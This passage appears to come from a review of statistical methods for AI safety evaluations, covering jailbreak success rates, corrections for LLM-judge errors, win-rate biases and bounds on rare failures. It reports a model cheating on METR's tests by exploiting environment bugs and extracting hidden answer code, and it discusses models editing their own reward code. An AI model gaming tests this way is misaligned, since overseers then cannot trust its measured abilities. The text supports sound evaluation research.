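The number of attempts can also decide which method ranks first. On another of the three models, one method led a second by 64% to 32% when the first could use up to 25 responses per request and the second only one. When Nguyen and colleagues limited both to five, the second method led by 66% to 16%. They also let the first method run fewer separate searches, so the limit on responses may not explain the whole reversal.

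The right number of attempts depends on the claim. One response per request is enough to estimate how often an ordinary user who asks once would get a harmful answer. A determined attacker can keep trying, so a claim about security needs a success rate for many attempts, and preferably a curve showing how that rate grows with each attempt.

### What does the judge count as a success?

The keyword check in the first table counts a response as a success if it contains none of the listed refusal phrases. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of one model's final responses to the method with the 96.0% rate, and 31 of them only restated the request. Restating a request isn't refusing it, but it doesn't help anyone do harm. The keyword check and the Qwen3 judge therefore measure different things, and the 96.0% is a poor estimate of how often the method gets harmful help.

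Neither the classifier nor the Qwen3 judge was stricter for every method. For the method in the first table, the classifier counted far more successes than Qwen3 did. For one of the other methods, the classifier counted no successes in 150 cases, while Qwen3 counted 56. If one judge had been consistently stricter, both might still have ranked the methods in the same order.

Averaging over methods doesn't remove the problem, and it adds another choice, whether to include the results for unmodified requests. The mean rate over the eight methods was 68.3% with the keyword check, 20.0% with the classifier and 26.8% with Qwen3. Including unmodified requests as a ninth row lowers these to 62.1%, 17.9% and 24.7%. As with the weighting of datasets, both averages are correct, but only the eight-method average covers attacks alone.

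Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that any of these differences are statistically significant. They ran the full experiment once, and nobody has independently checked the accuracy of their Qwen3 judge, which they also used to help construct some of the attacks. Two of the three models date from 2023, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. Still, changing the judge produced a gap of 93 points, which is far larger than sampling error on 50 requests.

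The requests can be invalid too. The earlier study of 17 methods reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in its political activities category. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one, be borderline for seven, and be clearly allowed for two. The study's method would count answers to the last two as successful attacks, even though the policy allows them.

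### Correcting for judge errors

Even when the judge applies the right definition, it will make mistakes. It can miss a real success, which is a false negative, or count a failed attempt as a success, which is a false positive. If the true success rate is θ, the judge will on average report

reported rate = s × θ + f × (1 − θ)

where s is the share of real successes that it catches and f is its false-positive rate.

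Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe systems can get different scores. Both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This would happen if, for example, the judge caught 76% of successful attacks and had a false-positive rate of 16% on the first system, but 90% and 30% on the second. They also cite a real case, a study whose judges often misclassified a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made that mistake with other models.

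False positives also build up when a request counts as a success if any attempt at it is judged successful. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that, if every attempt failed and the judge's errors were independent, a judge with a 1% false-positive rate would still report success on 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts each, and on 63% after 100. A judge that looks excellent on single responses may therefore be useless for measuring success over many attempts.

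If people label some of the responses, researchers can estimate s and f and solve the equation for the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which epidemiologists have used since the 1970s for imperfect medical tests:

corrected rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a judge marks 300 of a model's 1,000 responses as harmful, a reported rate of 30%. People then label another 200 responses by the same model, chosen at random, and find 50 harmful and 150 harmless. The judge correctly marks 45 of the 50 as harmful, so s is 90%, and wrongly marks 15 of the 150 as harmful, so f is 10%. The corrected rate is (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 25%.

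The interval has to include the uncertainty in s and f as well as in the reported rate. With p for the reported rate, n for the number of responses that only the judge scored, and m₁ and m₀ for the numbers that people labelled harmful and harmless,

SE² = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² × s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)²

In the example, this gives a standard error of 3.2 points and an interval of 18.7% to 31.3%. Lee and colleagues add an adjustment for small samples, which widens the interval to 18.5% to 31.7%. The judge's own interval, 27.2% to 32.8%, is less than half as wide, but it doesn't contain 25%.

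Prediction-powered inference uses the same human labels to correct the judge's rate on the large set. It adds the human rate minus the judge's rate, both measured on the labelled set. In the example, people marked 25% of the labelled responses as harmful and the judge marked 30%, so the correction is −5 points and the estimate is again 25%. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative.

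| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 1,000 responses | 30% | 27.2–32.8% |
| People alone, 200 responses | 25% | 19.0–31.0% |
| Correction with s and f | 25% | 18.7–31.3% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 25% | 19.8–30.2% |
| PPI++ | 25% | 20.7–29.3% |

The correction with s and f is slightly less precise here than using only the human labels and discarding the judge's 1,000 verdicts. Lee and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two models gave the better response. None of the seven judges they tested there was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to improve on human labels alone, though one judge was on AlpacaEval. Their corrected intervals on Chatbot Arena contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, as they should, but were 18 to 27 points wide. Most of the gains in preference-training papers would be too small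 to detect with intervals that wide.

Prediction-powered inference is more precise in the example, but it needs labelled responses that resemble the ones in the test. If the people had labelled an older batch in which half the responses were harmful, the judge's false positives and false negatives would have cancelled out. The basic version of prediction-powered inference would then have made no correction, leaving the estimate at 30%. The correction with s and f would still have given 25%, as long as the judge made errors at the same rates in both batches, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it.

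Both corrections assume the human labels are correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if the labels contain errors, s and f measure the judge's agreement with the human labeller, and the errors carry over into the corrected rate. Researchers can correct for this too if they know how often people err and if the judge doesn't tend to make the same mistakes. The second condition seems doubtful for confidently written but wrong responses, which could easily fool both the judge and the labeller.

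### Two models may need separate corrections

Human labels are expensive, so a paper might estimate the judge's error rates on one model and use them for every model in the table. Suppose the judge in the example marks 24% of a second model's responses as harmful. The second model looks safer by 6 points, with an interval of 2.1 to 9.9 if the two sets of responses are treated as independent. Correcting with the first model's error rates lowers the second model's rate to 17.5% and increases its lead to 7.5 points.

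Suppose people also label 200 of the second model's responses and find that the judge still flags 90% of the harmful ones but has a false-positive rate of only 2%. The corrected rate becomes (0.24 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 25%, the same as the first model's, and the interval for the difference runs from −7.6 to 7.6 points. The false-positive rate may be higher for the first model because it discusses dangerous topics to warn about them, and the judge flags the warnings as harmful.

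Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this can reverse a real comparison. The test was the biology section of MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge benchmark with known answers, so there was a true difference to check against. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of Gemma's lead were:

| Estimate | Gemma's lead (points) | 95% interval |
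|---|---|---|
| True difference | 4.8 | |
| Judge alone | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared s and f | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate s and f | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The uncorrected comparison puts the wrong model ahead with high confidence, and the shared correction makes the error much worse. Both corrections that use s and f divide by s − f, which was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. When s − f is close to 0, the judge is barely better than chance, and dividing by such a small number greatly magnifies small errors in the numerator. PPI++ gets the direction right, but its interval also misses the true difference.

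In mathematics, where the judge was better, the true difference was 0.3 points. The judge alone gave an estimate of −4.6, with an interval that excluded zero, while PPI++ gave −0.9, with an interval from −8.4 to 5.9.

These results show that researchers have to check a shared correction, although two subjects and one pair of models are too few to show how often it fails. The check requires labelling responses from each model, which is much of the work that sharing a correction was meant to avoid. For comparing two models, the safest of these options seems to be to label a random sample of each model's responses and use PPI++, provided that the judge is reasonably accurate on both models.

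Fiedler also says that papers using a model as the judge should report whether and how the rates are corrected, whether the evaluated models share a correction, what sources of randomness the intervals cover, and how accurate the judge is on each evaluated model, with intervals. If the judge turns out to be poor, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for the estimator that gives the best answer.

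### Opponents, order and length in win rates

A win rate also estimates a specific quantity, which *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) defines by the prompts, the opponent's responses and the preferences that decide each comparison.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains three starting models with several preference-training methods and measures how often each trained model beats its own starting model. The summary chart averages the three win rates for each method. These averages can be compared with one another because every method was tested against the same three opponents, but they can't be compared with the usual AlpacaEval scores, which use a different opponent. The standard deviations in the chart are taken over the three starting models, so they don't show how much the results would vary with other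 prompts or training seeds.

There is no general way to convert a win rate against one opponent into a win rate against another. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, a common statistical model of preferences implies that A beats C about 78% of the time. Zhang and Ranganath note that real preferences need not follow that model.

The judge may also favour whichever response it reads first. Suppose two methods are equally good, but the judge picks the first response 60% of the time. If the new method's response always comes first, its win rate on 805 prompts will be about 60%, with an interval of 56.6% to 63.4%, which looks like a clear win. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts gives 50%. Randomising the order for each pair also removes the bias on average, but leaves more noise.

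Length is harder to adjust for, because judges respond to it differently. In a side experiment, Nguyen and colleagues had three models rate answers, and longer versions with no added information, on a scale from 1 to 10. Two judges rated the longer versions higher, by 0.18 and 0.21 points, and the third rated them 0.28 points lower. Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that these differences are significant either. Still, an adjustment that suits one judge may be wrong for another.

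A length-controlled win rate also differs from an ordinary one because it estimates how often a model would win if length did not affect the verdict. The controlled rate is better for checking whether a method has merely taught a model to write more. But if users prefer fuller answers, it also removes some credit for real quality.

Asking the judge about the same pair several times averages out the randomness in its verdicts, but it doesn't remove any of these biases. A judge that always prefers the longer answer will choose it in every repeat. The verdicts on one pair count as a single observation, as do repeated responses to one item. Repetition also doesn't show whether people would agree with the judge. Fiedler notes that an uncorrected win rate estimates how often the judge prefers a model, which can differ from how often people do.

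### How should cheating be scored?

The same questions arise when nobody is attacking the model. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need. But Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task didn't allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

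The estimate depends on what METR does with those attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon (hours) | Confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard the attempt | about 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count it as success | over 270 | |

*OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports all three estimates and the interval for the second. The interval of 5 to 40 hours comes from a German blog post, *GPT-5.6 Sol trickst den eigenen Test aus*.

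Success rates measure different things depending on how cheating is counted. Counting it as failure, which is METR's usual rule, measures the length of tasks the model completes within the rules. This may understate the model's ability, because a model that takes a shortcut might also have managed the task honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets the test to accept its work, which is a poor guide to whether it could do a similar task with no hidden answer to find.

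Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated isn't neutral, because the model didn't cheat at random. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that discarding them removed data from some of METR's most informative tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval is almost 900 times the lower end.

The three treatments would give nearly the same answer for a model that rarely cheats, but for Sol the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Transformer puts the 11.3-hour estimate roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, but either of the other treatments could change that order. METR adds that the test prompts can influence how often a model cheats, so the result also depends partly on the set-up.

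Buntz quotes METR as concluding that "we do not consider any of these numbers to represent a robust measurement" of the model's capabilities. A table that gave only 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours, would have followed METR's usual rule and reported sampling uncertainty, but readers would not have known that the other two estimates fell outside that interval.

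## What should be reported when rare failures matter more than the average?

Even with a clear definition and an accurate judge, an average success rate counts every failure equally. Navaie argues that such averages suit capabilities research but not safety research. A safety claim is a claim that certain things won't happen, so the 0.1% of cases that failed are more informative than a score of 99.9%.

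An average can also improve when the model hasn't changed. If a model gives working instructions for a nerve agent in response to one of 100 requests, its failure rate is 1%. Adding 900 requests to the test that it handles easily lowers the rate to 0.1%, but the model still gives the instructions.

*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) similarly argues that on ordinary tasks, a random sample of problems may miss the few careless mistakes that would be fatal in a critical system. It proposes reporting the largest problem size up to which a model makes no errors. A small Qwen model's limit for multiplication was 0, 10, 6, 0 and 1 with five different prompts. The mean is 3.4, but for safety-critical uses the paper recommends the lowest value, which is 0 here.

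### When the average is still the right number

Navaie's argument holds for claims that something will almost never happen. Many alignment papers make a different kind of claim, for example that one training method produces fewer harmful answers than another. Comparing the two models' worst responses would use only two responses, while comparing their averages would use all of them.

Averages also work for harms that are common enough to measure. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI estimates the rates of different kinds of misbehaviour before it releases a model, using conversations like those the model will have in use. On a log scale, the estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the rates later measured in production. A high correlation is easier to achieve when some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, so a harder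 test is whether the estimates are more accurate than simply using the previous model's rates. The simulation beat this baseline in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where they changed less.

A worst-case result means little without a description of the search behind it, because it depends on how hard someone looked. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that passing a targeted set of tests doesn't prove a model is robust, although finding a failure mode proves that it isn't. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that exceeds some minimum share of all inputs and on which the model's average score is too low. In their framework, passing an audit rules out such groups only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find one whenever one exists.

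Researchers also can't use the search to estimate the average failure rate, because an auditor who finds a failure and then tries 20 similar prompts will probably see a much higher rate than ordinary users would.

### What zero failures show

Suppose a model handles 100 independent requests without a failure. The normal-approximation interval has zero width, as it did for 20 safe answers out of 20. A better approach is to ask how high the rate could be before a clean result became surprising. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

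(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The resulting approximation, called the rule of three, gives 3% for 100 trials, while the exact bound is 2.95%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided version, which replaces 0.05 with 0.025 and gives 3.6%. The one-sided bound is enough when the only question is how high the failure rate could be.

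To show that a rate is below 1 in 10,000, researchers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If failures do occur, they need more:

| Failures observed | Upper bound on the rate after n trials | Trials needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 105,000 |

A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 still means about 100 failures in a million uses. Navaie notes that commercial aviation aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure. Navaie uses the aviation target only as an analogy, since alignment researchers lack the base rates and stable conditions needed to make such a target meaningful.

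The bound also assumes independent trials and a judge that catches every failure. If the 30,000 prompts are 100 versions each of 300 scenarios, and all versions of a scenario pass or fail together, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. If the judge catches only 80% of failures, the bound for independent prompts rises from 3/n to 3.75/n.

Finally, the bound applies only to the kind of prompts the researchers tested. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example in which one prompt in a hundred million is likely to make a model comply with a harmful request. A test of a million prompts would probably include no such prompt, but ten billion uses would include about a hundred.

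Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change the estimated chance of a harmful response. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimated that Llama 3.1 8B had about a 1 in 7 million chance of responding harmfully to a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. For one rewording, the estimate was about 1 in 700. That was the highest of 25 estimates, so it may be somewhat inflated, but selection alone is unlikely to explain a factor of 10,000.

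### Summaries to print beside the mean

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 has a 50% chance of producing a harmful response, and every other prompt has a chance of 1 in 10,000. The mean risk is 0.06% whatever the size of the test, but the highest risk among the tested prompts depends on how many are tested. A test with 100 prompts has a 10% chance of including at least one of the dangerous ones, a test with 1,000 has a 63% chance, and a test with 10,000 almost certainly includes one.

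| Summary | What happens with more testing |
|---|---|
| Number of failures at each level of severity | The counts grow with the number of trials, but the rates settle |
| Failure rate in the worst category | Settles with more prompts per category, but tends to rise with more categories |
| 99th percentile of per-prompt risk | Settles with more prompts and more responses to each |
| Highest per-prompt risk in the test | Can only stay the same or rise as prompts are added |
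| Share of prompts with at least one failure in k responses | Settles with more prompts, but rises with k |

Failure counts are the easiest to interpret, and they keep a serious failure from being hidden by an average. *PresenceBench* (2026), which tests how models adapt to a user's state, reports its safety failures separately but doesn't group them by severity. Human raters found 13 failures in 360 cases, or 3.6%, with an exact interval of 1.9% to 6.1%. One experimental condition had six failures in 72 cases, and the unmodified condition had one in 72. The difference is 6.9 percentage points, but its interval of −0.6 to 15.7 includes zero, so the paper does not claim that the experimental condition is less safe.

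Selection bias inflates the failure rate of the worst category, just as it inflates a best score. If 20 categories all have a true failure rate of 5%, and each is tested with 20 prompts, the worst observed rate will be about 16% on average. With 200 prompts per category, this falls to about 8%. Splitting a test into more and smaller categories therefore makes the worst result look worse, even when the categories are equally safe.

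A high percentile of per-prompt risk is less sensitive to one extreme prompt, but it leaves out everything beyond the chosen cutoff. In the example above, the 99th percentile is 0.01% because dangerous prompts make up only 0.1% of the total. Estimating a high percentile accurately also requires many responses per prompt. If every prompt has a true risk of 1% and researchers collect ten responses to each, about 10% of prompts will have at least one failure. The observed 99th percentile will be 10%, ten times the true value.

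The share of prompts with at least one failure in k responses suits claims about persistent attackers, but means nothing without k. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak:

| Model | One response | At least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
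| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The first column uses the model's most likely wording and the second uses random sampling, so the columns differ in more than the number of responses. Judge errors could also account for some of the increase, because false positives build up over repeated responses. Here a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would alone produce a reported failure on 63% of requests. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that this judge's rate is lower, at least on Olmo's responses. A reader would want people to check a sample of the flagged responses before taking the 74.0% literally.

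Researchers who can't sample thousands of responses per request can sample a few and estimate what thousands would show. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) does this by fitting a distribution of success rates across requests.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap between the two usual kinds of test. Ordinary sampling measures how often a failure occurs but becomes too imprecise when failures are very rare. Red-teaming finds extreme failures but doesn't show how probable they are. Several papers try to fill this gap.

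Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a paper mostly by Anthropic researchers, use the fact that a query can have some chance of producing a harmful response even if the model refused it during the test. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, p, and convert it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They take the ten highest scores in the evaluation and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high. Extending this line gives the score that one query in n should reach:

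ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

Here a is the slope of the line, which is negative, and b is its intercept. On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 has a p of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 1%. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Reducing −ln p by a third twice more gives a p of 4.6% for one query in 10,000 and 13% for one in 100,000.

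To test this, Jones and colleagues generated queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. In most of these tests, p was the probability that the model would output one specific harmful sentence, which is easy to compute but much lower than the probability that it would give a harmful answer of any kind.

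The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The other 28% must therefore have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. For misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the share within a factor of ten rose to 86%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

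A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku was more realistic because it counted any response containing a key term for making the substance. Its average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. None of the experiments extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, and all drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same source.

Schwarzer and Niekum later tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, with p as the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The method underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, the forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, although it extrapolated from 250 prompts to only 2,050.

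The method assumes that the line stays straight and that the evaluation includes the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. If a rare kind is missing, fitting a better line won't help, since the other prompts may contain no information about it. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training models to make their worst risks easier to forecast. The eleven results all come from one source of prompts and a narrow measure of harm, but they show that the earlier paper's accuracy won't necessarily hold elsewhere.

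Angell and colleagues estimate the risk of each query more directly. They steer a copy of the model toward harmful responses, then weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. For example, if 50 of 500 responses are harmful and each is 1,000 times less likely under the original, the estimated risk is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling 500 responses from the original model would produce no harmful responses about 95% of the time.

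This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses to match estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples. It requires access to the model's weights. The paper's lowest estimates, one of which is 5 in a trillion, are too low to confirm with 10,000 samples.

Eshra and colleagues use only the model's responses to estimate the probability of a rare failure. Their method finds the prompts with the most severe responses, looks for still worse ones among similar prompts, and multiplies the fractions that pass each stage. For example, if three stages each keep a tenth and 20% of responses in the last stage are severe enough, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models write far too much or repeat themselves. But their prompts come from random points in another model's internal representation of words, and the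 estimates changed substantially with the choice of that model. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn against treating these probabilities as estimates of failure rates in real use.

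## How should an alignment paper report its results?

Most of the advice so far comes from statistics, and some machine-learning researchers think papers already contain too much of it. Their objections also apply to alignment papers, but less strongly when a paper makes a claim about safety.

### Are error bars worth the trouble?

In his original post against the NeurIPS checklist, Ben Recht asks who benefits when authors explain the normal approximation behind their error bars. If a test has only 15 questions, he would rather people read the answers. He finds it interesting if a machine solves even one very hard problem, whatever its average score. He also points out that authors have to describe their error bars but don't have to release their code.

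Jessica Hullman disagrees in her post *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models* (2025) and the comments below it. She argues that authors usually imply their method should replace earlier ones, rather than claiming only that it performed best in the few settings they tried. She asks what would bring such claims into line with the evidence, if not better reporting of uncertainty.

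In *metascience of pull requests* (2025), Recht says conferences should require only openness about code, data and models, so that readers can try a method and decide for themselves. He also agrees with a commenter that systematic errors matter more than sampling errors. Testing on more items wouldn't reduce a systematic error, such as one caused by a judge that counts the wrong thing.

Error bars can miss systematic errors, as they would in an example from Williams (2026), *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*. Williams compares two programs that detect whether a mouse is visible in a video. The difference between their scores had a tiny p-value, 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹, but the scoring rule treated the programs' outputs as reliable probabilities, and one program's weren't. After a standard rescaling of both programs' outputs, the data no longer showed which program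 was better.

Still, a better judge wouldn't show whether a 3-point lead on 200 requests was luck. Neither would rerunning the paper's code, which would use the same 200 requests. Many readers also can't rerun an experiment, because it costs too much, the model is proprietary, or the test's creators keep the questions private so that models can't train on them. A good compromise is to publish every system's score on every item. The file is small, and anyone can use it to calculate a paired interval or look for items that the judge scored wrongly.

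Hullman's post discusses an article by the statistician Weijie Su, who argues that language models need statistical foundations. Andrew Gelman, also a statistician, takes a position between Su and Recht in *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes* (2025). He thinks new statistical ideas would be useful for language models but aren't strictly needed. He calls the NeurIPS checklist "ridiculously detailed" but rejects Recht's description of statistics as a set of arbitrary rules. Recht quotes with approval a passage in which Gelman describes Recht's view as allowing rules made "for safety or public policy reasons". This exception covers a good deal of alignment research, because a company might release a model if a paper wrongly claims that a filter stops an attack, whereas a false claim that a training method adds a point to a coding score will probably waste some of other teams'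 time before they discover the error.

### When one example is enough

Some alignment papers set out to show that a model can do something, such as edit the code that calculates its own reward. If the aim is only to refute the claim that the model never does this, one verified transcript is enough, and the paper doesn't need a rate or a confidence interval. Recht's remark about a single hard problem is the same argument applied to abilities.

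A demonstration shows that a behaviour can happen, but not how often. Researchers usually arrange the conditions to bring the behaviour out, with special training or carefully chosen prompts, so even an exact rate from the experiment would be a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use. They should still report how many attempts they made, because a reader would want to know whether the behaviour appeared once in five attempts or once in 50,000.

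Many demonstrations also include a comparison, which needs statistics. Suppose a model edits its reward code in 7 of 10,000 independent attempts after some training, and a control model without the training never does in 10,000 attempts. If the training made no difference, each of the seven cases would be equally likely to come from either model, and the chance that all seven came from the same one would be 1 in 64, or about 1.6%. That is fairly good evidence that the training caused the behaviour. But if the researchers had run the control model only 1,000 times, they would see zero cases about half the time even if the two models behaved identically.

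### Thresholds, intervals and probabilities

The commenter whom Recht sides with also asks why anyone would test whether two different models perform exactly the same when we already know they don't. This is a good objection to significance tests, but it doesn't apply to confidence intervals, which show how large the difference might be.

Williams repeats several warnings from the American Statistical Association, including that a p-value doesn't measure the size or importance of an effect, and that nobody should base a conclusion only on whether it falls below a threshold. Suppose two models disagree on 7% of 100,000 items and one leads by 0.3 points. The p-value is about 0.0003, and the interval runs from 0.1 to 0.5 points. In the invented example, A's 3-point lead on 200 harmful requests has a p-value of 0.18 and an interval of −0.6 to 6.6 points. A reader who saw only the p-values would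 pay attention to the first result, but the intervals show that the second could be a much larger improvement.

Researchers who want to report the size of an effect can usually just give the difference in percentage points. Standardised measures are harder to interpret. One that Williams describes, Cohen's g, is the winner's share of the items on which only one of the two systems succeeded, minus one half. A's lead on the harmful requests (10 items to 4) gives 0.21, which counts as a medium effect on the usual scale. If A won 7 of the harmless requests and B won 4, A's lead would also be 3 percentage points, but g would be 0.14, a small effect.

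Williams would replace significance tests with Bayesian comparisons. Researchers first choose a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter, such as less than one point either way. They then calculate the probability that the true difference falls inside the region, above it or below it. If one of these probabilities reaches a level such as 95%, they conclude that the difference falls there. Otherwise, they report that the result is inconclusive.

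For the harmful requests, with flat priors and a region of one point either way, the probabilities are roughly:

| Conclusion | Probability |
|---|---|
| A is safer by more than 1 point | 85% |
| The difference is at most 1 point | 13% |
| B is safer by more than 1 point | 2% |

None of them reaches 95%, so the question is unresolved, but the table is much more informative than "not significant". It also distinguishes weak data from good evidence that two methods are about equally good, which a significance test does not.

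The ordinary significance test and the Bayesian analysis sometimes disagree. Williams compares two systems that try to recognise naturally occurring sentences in a mix of two languages. For Danish and English, the first system alone was right on 198 items, and the second alone was right on 159. The ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.045, which is just significant. The Bayesian analysis gives a 57% chance that the first system is better by a meaningful amount and a 43% chance that the two are practically equivalent.

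That analysis defines the region of practical equivalence by each system's share of the disagreements, which seems a poor choice for safety rates. A 10-to-4 split would give the same result on 200 requests as on 20,000, although A's lead would be 3 percentage points in the first case and 0.03 in the second. The table above avoids this by defining the region in percentage points.

Bayesian methods still require judgment, since authors choose the region and the 95% level, and could do so after seeing the results. Williams also suggests that this approach reduces the problem of multiple comparisons. It does discourage claims about trivial differences, but with a flat prior, the estimate for the best of ten methods is still centred on its observed score, which is too high on average. A hierarchical model over the methods would reduce this bias, but Williams leaves that to future work.

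When the test is reasonably large and the prior is flat, Bayesian intervals are nearly the same as ordinary confidence intervals. Authors who report the paired difference with either kind of interval give readers most of what they need.

### What to settle before the final test

Researchers should first write down the claim they hope to make, because the rest of the design depends on it. Williams distinguishes between claims that compare trained models on one task, training methods on one task, and training methods across many tasks. The invented experiment has one model per method, so it can compare the models but gives little information about the methods.

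A paper's claim determines which quantity it should estimate. A claim about a fixed list of 200 requests needs a different uncertainty interval from a claim about similar requests, so Keller and colleagues recommend that evaluators say which kind of accuracy they mean and disclose the assumptions behind their analysis.

Next, the team should choose one main comparison before seeing the scores, for example "the mean difference between A and B over the three datasets, with equal weights". Otherwise, it can pick whichever column looks best.

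Preregistration means agreeing on the objectives and methods before collecting data. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls it best practice for AI evaluations. In its version, a team documents and approves both the experiments and draft reports of the results before working with the model. A research group could do the same by drawing up its results table with empty cells. Gelman also values preregistration, though he wouldn't require it. Authors should still be free to report interesting findings they didn't plan for, as long as they label them exploratory.

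### How many items does the comparison need?

A power calculation shows how many items a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. Miller gives a formula for paired comparisons. For a 5% significance threshold and 80% power, with one response per item, it becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the item differences / gap²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold. The 0.84 comes from the 80% power, because 80% of a bell curve lies below the point 0.84 standard deviations above its centre. When every score is 0 or 1, the variance of the differences is the share of items on which the methods disagree, minus the square of the gap between their average scores.

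In the invented example, A's and B's models disagree on 14 of 200 harmful requests, or 7%. To detect a true gap of 3 points,

variance = 0.07 − 0.03² = 0.0691

n = 7.85 × 0.0691 / 0.03² ≈ 603

So the team needs about 600 requests, but it has only 200. With 200, it would have about a 36% chance of a significant result if the true gap were 3 points. The smallest gap it could detect with 80% power is about 5 points.

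The number of items rises quickly as the gap shrinks or as the methods disagree more often:

| Gap to detect | Items needed if the methods disagree on 7% | Items needed if they disagree on 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5,500 | 15,700 |
| 2 points | 1,400 | 3,900 |
| 3 points | 600 | 1,700 |
| 5 points | 210 | 620 |

These are numbers of independent items, so 600 paraphrases of 30 scenarios would not be enough. The calculation leaves out variation between training runs. Researchers have to estimate the share of disagreements from a small pilot or earlier results on similar models. If that estimate is uncertain, it's safer to plan for a higher share.

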